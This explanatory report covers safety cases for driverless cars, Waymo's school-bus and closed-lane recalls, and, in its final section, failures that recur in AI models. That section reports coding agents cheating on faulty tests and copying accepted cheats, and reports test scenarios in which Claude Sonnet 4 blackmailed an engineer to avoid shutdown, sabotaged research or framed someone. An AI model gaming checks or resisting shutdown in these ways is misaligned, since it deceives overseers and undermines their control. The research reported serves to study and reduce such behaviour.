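Crash records, staged tests and simulations each cover part of the risk, and before every release somebody has to judge whether together they are enough. A safety case is a developer's written argument that they are. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, traces the practice to older industries that were required, often after a disaster, to show how they would achieve adequate safety. One inquiry it cites examined the 1988 explosion that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, the judge who led it, recommended that operators give the regulator a written safety case for each platform, and Britain made this law in 1992.

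Before safety cases were required, British inspectors had mostly checked offshore platforms against detailed rules. Such rules are a specification, and they fail where their writers missed something. A safety case instead requires the operator, who knows the equipment best, to find the hazards and explain why the precautions are adequate. This approach is attractive for driverless cars because no regulator could write a complete set of rules for good driving. But the regulator then depends on the company to look hard for hazards.

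### From a claim down to its evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety case writers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can test each one. Every step also depends on assumptions, which a careful writer records beside the claim.

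In a hypothetical safety case, a developer claims that its car yields to pedestrians who cross in front of it at night. "Yields" is too vague to test, so the developer sets an acceptance criterion of at most one failure per three million miles of night driving. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have pedestrian injury crashes at about that rate, day and night combined. The claim then divides into three subclaims.

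| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a pedestrian at least 40 metres away | Night tests on a track with dummies | The dummies resemble the people the car will meet |
| The planner begins to brake within half a second | Simulations of recorded crossings | Simulated pedestrians move as real ones do |
| The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² or more | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | The fleet's tyres are as good as the test car's |

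The argument connecting them is a stopping-distance calculation. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres before it brakes and about 19 more while braking, so it stops with nearly 14 metres to spare.

The developer also has to show that the car does this reliably. If a car meets such a pedestrian once in 2,000 miles, the criterion allows one failure in 1,500 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 4,500 staged crossings without a failure, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Six hundred crossings without a failure would support only a weaker claim, of at most one failure per 400,000 miles.

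The assumption about the dummies is the most likely to fail. Suppose 2% of real pedestrians look unlike any dummy, perhaps because they are lying in the road or pushing a loaded bicycle, and the car fails to yield to 5% of those pedestrians. It then fails once in 1,000 encounters, or once in two million miles, and misses the criterion even though every test result is genuine. The developer could check the assumption by counting how often cars in service first detect a pedestrian at less than 40 metres. If the count is higher than expected from the tests, the developer can correct the safety case before anybody is hurt.

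### What the four standards add

ISO 26262, published in 2011, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt somebody, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the development work must be. The avoidance rating was meant mainly to assess what a driver could do, and in 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that the industry was still working out how to credit a driverless car with controlling a dangerous event itself.

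ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that a car causes without any malfunction. The analysis starts with a triggering condition, such as low sun, that exposes a weakness in the design and leads to hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nothing brings the situation under control.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It mostly lists topics that whoever writes the case must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the two other ISO documents to machine learning, with guidance on choosing training data, testing trained models and monitoring them in use.

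ALVINN's swerve at the bridge is a convenient way to compare them.

| Document | What an engineer applying it would consider at the bridge |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Whether the camera, computer or code malfunctioned (none did) |
| ISO 21448 | Whether a road without grass could trigger dangerous steering |
| UL 4600 | Whether the case justifies its claim for roads unlike the training road |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether the training drive should have included bridges and guardrails |

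ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing specification failures because it names both insufficient specification and insufficient performance as possible causes of harm. Engineers who follow it therefore have to consider both sides of the dispute over specification and capability. Under the standard, Uber's rule of discarding a pedestrian's motion history counts as a possible cause of harm, even though an analysis of malfunctions would miss it because the software did what its designers intended.

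Engineers can trace the path from trigger to harm only for hazards they have identified, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. ISO 21448 calls for a search for unknown hazards, but engineers cannot know when they have found them all.

### Waymo's safety case

The top claim in Waymo's case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from the standards and resembles the definition of vehicle safety in American law. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The claim is therefore partly a judgement about what the public will accept, and at present Waymo makes that judgement.

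Waymo sorts hazards into three classes:

- Architectural hazards come from how the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot left by the placement of sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car.

For behavioural hazards, Waymo also distinguishes between conflicts that its car starts and conflicts that it responds to. The distinction matters because a car that is excellent at responding to other people's mistakes may still make new kinds of mistakes itself.

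In 2025 Waymo published the twelve criteria it applies before a release. They form the main branches of its case.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Known hazards, from malfunctions to foreseeable misuse, and the safeguards against them |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | The tests attached to each written requirement |
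| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by others, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Traffic laws, translated into testable requirements |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, and riders of scooters and motorcycles |
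| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each reported bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New dangers on the road, and whether to suspend service |

Verification mainly catches departures from the specification. Risk management is better suited to finding failures in the specification itself, because engineers compare what the car did, or would do in simulation, with what they intended, and look for missing requirements. Some of the criteria measure the company's diligence more than the car's driving. The system safety criterion, for example, depends partly on the share of planned analyses that engineers have finished.

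Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the new software. A steering committee of senior managers turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board can also limit a release by capping the fleet's mileage, dividing that mileage among cities or introducing the software in stages. It approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower one after a disappointing result.

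The final judgement on the twelve results is qualitative because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks in a single number. A weak result does not automatically stop a release, although they report that single events have blocked some deployments and restricted others. They leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

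A criterion also protects only against the situations its targets reflect. Waymo already had a criterion for stranded cars before the San Francisco power cut, with targets that accounted for fleet size.

Most of the people who check the case are employees. Certified safety specialists who did not design the release process write it, the owners of the criteria review it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Outsiders have examined narrower matters. IIHS checked Waymo's crash rate using the company's own reports and mileage, and Waymo has commissioned audits of particular programmes, including remote assistance. An outsider still cannot reconstruct a release decision without the targets and results. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of the criteria, presents publishing them as a step towards a common approach, because the industry has no agreed way to decide when a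 car is ready.

### Aurora's published outline

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the structure of its safety case online since 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, stays safe when something fails, improves as the company learns of problems, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy organisation. The structure is derived from one that Uber's self-driving division published in 2019, after the Tempe crash. Aurora bought that division in 2021.

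The outline is easier to criticise than Waymo's criteria, since a reader can follow each claim through its branches and see what is missing. But it leaves out most of the evidence. Aurora completed the case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, before starting driverless deliveries there in 2025. It had reported progress to investors as a percentage of the case completed. This let investors follow the work, but it gave managers a reason to close claims on schedule. The percentage could also rise while the most dangerous claim stayed open.

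Waymo's account has more detail on how a company decides on a release, and Aurora's has more on how the argument fits together, but an outsider cannot check the conclusion from either one.

### Where the law requires one

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor their vehicles after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft emphasised safety cases instead of a single performance threshold.

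The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, so an official body examines the safety case before sale. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) said the rules would enter into force in late July 2026. That date may be right only for the Global Technical Regulation, because members of the treaty behind the UN Regulation have six months to object.

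Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false or misleading safety information. It leaves the contents of an application to later regulations. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case, and the government's code of practice already tells companies to prepare one for trials. In 2025 the government said it would put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

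No federal law in the United States requires a safety case for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. The American delegation supported the UN texts, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that the texts have no legal force in the country unless NHTSA writes its own rule. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing driverless fleets. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme too weak.

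The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced in February, would forbid the sale of an automated driving system without a safety case. The manufacturer would have to describe its hazard analyses and acceptance criteria, and explain how the system detects school buses and obeys traffic law. The manufacturer would need a separate safety case for each version of the system, but would have to give it to the regulator only on request. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. By June, the parties on the responsible committee had not reached agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

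The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers commercial vehicles such as lorries. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that a driverless vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, but it had not become law by mid-November. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted the incoming Democratic majority to abandon the bill, but the committee's likely next chair did not intend to start again.

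The two bills set different tests, and a vehicle could meet the second but not the first, as the school bus example suggests.

State requirements vary. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 would require permit applications to include a safety case. Texas has a new authorisation system, which ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in June. The system relies on companies' statements that their vehicles meet listed conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and reach a safe stop, and does not require a safety case.

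NHTSA is working on a different kind of requirement. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants tests of "behavioral competencies" so that manufacturers can know with certainty whether a vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Fixed tests are easier to enforce than an argument, and a company cannot pass them by being persuasive. But they have the same weakness as the old offshore rules. A safety case would complement the tests by making the company explain what they leave out.

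### Three objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Somebody who sets out to show that a system is safe looks for supporting evidence and tends to discount the rest. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to use what they find to change the design. Waymo replies that it separates the people who write the case from those whose work it assesses, and publishes its approach for others to criticise. The separation should help, though the writers and reviewers still work for a company that wants to launch. Publishing the approach helps less. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 account of it as "a methods paper, not a results paper", so a biased selection of evidence would not show up in it.

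Critics also warn of paper safety, in which the safety case replaces the work of finding and fixing hazards. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the crash, was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. The people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as a formality. Waymo's good crash record could similarly lead people to assume that new software is safe.

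Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would think about danger instead of reassurance. Defenders of safety cases are right that the Nimrod case was badly done, but if experienced contractors can apply the method so badly, somebody able to reject the result needs to check it.

Koopman complains that companies ask for the public's trust while keeping their evidence private. Developers answer that a full safety case would reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that an attacker could use. That is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator or an independent assessor who must keep them confidential. At a hearing on the SELF DRIVE Act, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the bill did not require companies to submit their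 safety cases routinely, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. A regulator that sees a case only on request must first suspect a problem, which may not happen until after a crash.

### Whether safety cases have made cars safer

Waymo has a detailed safety case and a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but this does not show that the safety case caused the low rate. Waymo also has years of testing, expensive sensors and enough money to delay a launch. A company with those advantages might have equally safe cars without a safety case. Few other companies publish the mileage needed for a comparison. Waymo's safety case also did not prevent the faults behind its 2026 recalls.

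There is some reason to think the work behind a safety case improves safety. If single events have blocked deployments, as Waymo reports, then its review changes which software reaches the road. But the company does not say how many releases it has blocked or what would have happened without the review. The same engineers might have stopped the same software after an ordinary test.

The evidence therefore supports two explanations at least equally well: careful companies may be more likely to write safety cases, or writing them may make companies careful. The new laws may help show which is right, since some countries will require an authority to examine the safety case before release and others will not. Comparing predictions with results would be quicker. Waymo estimates each new release's crash rate in advance and later checks the estimate against the fleet's performance. If it published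 both figures, outsiders could see how often its safety case had been right.

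## Incident reports, recalls and fixes that did not hold

A safety case predicts how cars will behave, and only service on real roads can test the prediction fully. In the United States, a company reports a crash, a regulator investigates, the company recalls the vehicles and changes the software, and the regulator checks whether the change worked. Since 2025, two faults in Waymo's cars have tested this process. The cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and they continued to do both after Waymo updated its software to prevent it.

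### From a crash report to a recall query

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies at first had one day to report a serious crash. That deadline applied to Cruise's incomplete first report in 2023. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of trivial damage.

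Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a typical entry. In May 2026 a driverless Waymo Jaguar and a passenger car collided on a freeway in clear weather, with no reported injuries. The company fills in the form, which gives the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. A report is not a finding of fault.

A report can start an investigation quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day, said the child had minor injuries, and filed the required report five days later. The agency opened an investigation. But the reporting order covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without touching anybody, or drives between cones into an empty lane, triggers no report.

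A company that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA and describe a remedy. It can file before the remedy exists, as Waymo did in May 2026 for cars that drove into floodwater, and NHTSA then requires an amended report. If failures continue after the remedy, the agency can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Much of the evidence in ordinary recalls comes from owners. NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025), the closing record of an unrelated query, lists 63 reports. Waymo owns all its cars, so the agency has to rely on passengers, schools, police and the company instead.

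The NTSB investigates selected incidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order a recall. California has more direct power because driverless cars need state permits to operate there. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and in what conditions they may drive, known as their operational design domain, and can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. The Public Utilities Commission separately regulates passenger service. After the DMV approved a wider domain for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

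### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo that stopped for a school bus but did not stay stopped. According to NHTSA, the car steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media coverage of the incident.

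Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

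Better predictions would have prevented many of these violations, so the fault was partly one of capability. But the software also ranked clearing the way above staying put, which was a specification failure. Even if a car had really been blocking a school bus with its stop arm out, the software as designed could have driven on and broken the law. The feature predated the August release, so this fault in the priorities had apparently stayed hidden until the new predictions exposed it.

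The filing gives this chronology for 2025:

- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on before the stop arm is in. Waymo's monitoring records the event, which engineers later identify as the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause.
- **30 October:** A safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule.
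- **5 to 17 November:** The fix reaches all affected cars.
- **2 December:** Waymo's Safety Board, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decides on a recall.

NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) the day after the board's decision. The company announced the recall on 5 December. It said its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, despite the Texas authorities' request that it do so, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of them already updated.

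The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

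The immediate cause of this incident differed from the one in the recall. The car requested help at the right moment and followed the answer, so changing its priorities would not have prevented the violation. The request suggests that the software had not established whether the signals were on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

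The published counts differ partly because they measure different things. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, or 20 by January according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo's filing includes only the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault in the recall, the last on 14 November 2025. NHTSA's total is confidential.

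Without that total, outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. Waymo says the fault appeared eight weeks before the update was complete. If violations continued until about March, the period after the update contains roughly 15 school weeks. If 20 violations came before the update was complete and 21 after, most would have followed the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.4. That would be a real improvement, but the problem would be far from solved. Waymo's statement about citations is also weaker than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and decides to issue one.

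### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a company committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures.

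On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

According to the June filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a specification failure and the second a capability failure, but the filing does not break the incidents down by cause. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car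 had the new software.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. Rivers reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

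California's DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order will stand until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. On 17 November Waymo said it had paused freeway service elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had been using freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

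Waymo told Newsweek that it would keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). According to KQED, the order covers testing as well as service, so it is unclear whether Waymo can run those tests in California.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that this happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. In June, TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had objected that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. Both statements may be accurate, since a car that handles nearly all closures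 could still fail repeatedly if it meets enough of them.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. At the end of November, it still had no software remedy for closed lanes.

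### Waymo's software recalls

Press reports counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the November filings bring the total to eight.

| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | 672 | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update |
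| December 2025 | Cars drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | 3,791 | Interim: stricter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development; no public freeway rides meanwhile |
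| November 2026 | Cars did not respond properly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software update |

These totals count all vehicles with the affected software, whether or not each one made the mistake, so they rise as the fleet grows. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls. That is the June figure, which covered only freeway-capable cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also include the sixth generation. The school-bus query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, perhaps because Waymo has retired some of the older cars.

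The two faults that clearly recurred involved school buses and closed lanes. The pole and barrier recalls are arguably related to each other, because in both cases the cars hit stationary objects that a careful driver would have avoided.

### Why a fix may cover only the reported cases

Several faults can cause the same violation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes ten school buses a week. In six cases the software drives on to clear the way, in three it misses the flashing lights, and in one a remote assistant gives the wrong answer. If engineers diagnose and completely fix only the first fault, the fleet will still illegally pass four buses a week.

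Engineers naturally test a fix by replaying recorded violations with the new software, but this can hide remaining failures. Suppose the software passes all of 20 such recordings. Even if they were a random sample of encounters with school buses, it could still fail in one encounter out of seven, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. The recordings are not a random sample, because they all come from the old software's mistakes, and the new software may make different ones. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the school-bus fix in its filing but did not describe the tests.

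The closed-lane incidents suggest a fix that was too narrow in another way. Human drivers know a general rule to keep out of any part of the road that someone with authority has closed, whether the closure is marked by a sign on a ramp, a line of cones, a row of police cars or an officer's raised hand. Waymo's cars failed with each of these in turn. After the April incidents the company worked on information about planned closures, but in May its cars drove between cones. The June recall was about construction zones, but the traffic break in November involved no construction. The new recall refers more broadly to closed lanes, which may mean Waymo has redefined the problem.

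Adding the general rule to the software would not be enough, because the car must still recognise a closure. If it treats every stray cone as one, it may brake hard or stop on a freeway, where a following lorry could hit it. Waymo's cars drove into some zones while trying to avoid other hazards, so giving closures higher priority may weaken the response to something else. The school-bus rule creates a similar conflict, because a car that never moves could block an ambulance. Engineers therefore have to test each fix on both the situations the old priorities handled badly and those they handled well.

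Better recognition alone may solve much of this. Waymo has not published the cause of the October and November incidents, and NHTSA has not determined why the cars kept passing school buses. Until they do, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fixes failed because the specification was too narrow or because the software did not meet it.

### Who found the faults

Waymo's own monitoring caught many problems, including the first known school-bus event, and the company restricted freeway driving within a day of the worst incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. But the federal school-bus investigation began with a video, and much of the public count of violations comes from a district whose buses have cameras that film passing vehicles. A city without such cameras might have as many violations and record none. The eight closed-lane incidents in October and early November became widely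 known only after the DMV acted, and it is unclear when the regulators learned of them.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, even if the car hit nothing. The notices are a new source of evidence.

The recall process made public the faults and at least a partial explanation of them. It changed the cars less than the word "recall" suggests, because Waymo had installed the school-bus and hand-signal updates before it filed. Central control of the fleet makes repairs fast. The school-bus fix reached 3,067 cars in 12 days, whereas owners of ordinary cars may take months to visit a dealer, and some never go. Central control also spread the faulty August release through the fleet.

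Regulators were much slower to act on school buses than on freeways. NHTSA opened its school bus query almost a year after the date Waymo gave for the completed remedy, and the cars kept encountering school buses in the meantime. The DMV acted two days after the freeway incident near Burlingame. Freeways are easier to remove from an operational design domain because a car can take another route, while a school bus may stop on almost any street. A narrower limit was possible, such as keeping the cars away from schools when buses are running, but Waymo had already refused a request to suspend service.

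## Which driving failures recur in general-purpose models

Unlike the recalled Waymo software, which only drove cars on a known set of roads, a general-purpose model such as a large language model is used for many tasks. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which use software tools to work through many steps with little human direction. They train the models in much the same ways as driving policies: to predict what people did (or, here, wrote), to imitate chosen examples and to earn rewards. The same faults could therefore appear, and researchers can look for them in thousands of runs without endangering anyone.

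### Length, agreement and a name

Developers often train a language model with rewards from a second network, a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to favour length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues showed that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that language models gained from training on human preferences.

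Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five such cues in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one cue. Reward models chose the answer with more of the cue over 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of cases. The team's remedy, which resembled Pomerleau's painted guardrails, was to add training pairs in which the answer with more of the cue was worse. This reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

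Good behaviour can also depend on a cue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario where an AI agent could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less often when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The paper's explanation is that safety training had shaped how the model behaves as Claude, and that under another name it fell back on how AIs behave in its early training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. The name reduced the misbehaviour but did not prevent it, much as grass kept ALVINN on most of the highway.

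Underspecification recurs too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment training (training meant to instil good values and behaviour). The models learned different values, so the alignment examples alone did not determine which.

### Cheating on a faulty test

Coding agents can often pass an automatic check without doing the work, and many have done so, like the simulated cars that drove around red-light lines. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so an agent can pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this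 and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

Most of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of those working alone, 7% cheated, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

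Agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. Vaid planted cheats in that record and labelled them as accepted. Three of the models responded as follows.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

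Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated as well. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, since they copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why so many copied code marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked well unless the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

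These percentages show that how a model behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. They do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because no problem could be passed honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Whether this is a specification failure depends on whether one looks at the instructions or the automatic check. An agent that followed the instructions perfectly would not have cheated, so by that standard the fault lies in capability or training. But the check accepted cheats and rejected honest code, so if a developer used its labels as a reward, a model could earn the maximum by cheating.

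Even a sound automatic check covers only work that software can grade. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planners that scored well on nuScenes but drove badly in closed-loop tests had a similar gap between what nuScenes measured and what their developers wanted.

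### Training on cases like the test

Waymo's school-bus update had changed the behaviour it targeted, but the cars kept passing buses. Kutasov and colleagues in effect ran a controlled experiment on that kind of repair. They used three tests in which an AI agent had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data.

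| Added training | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that weigh the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

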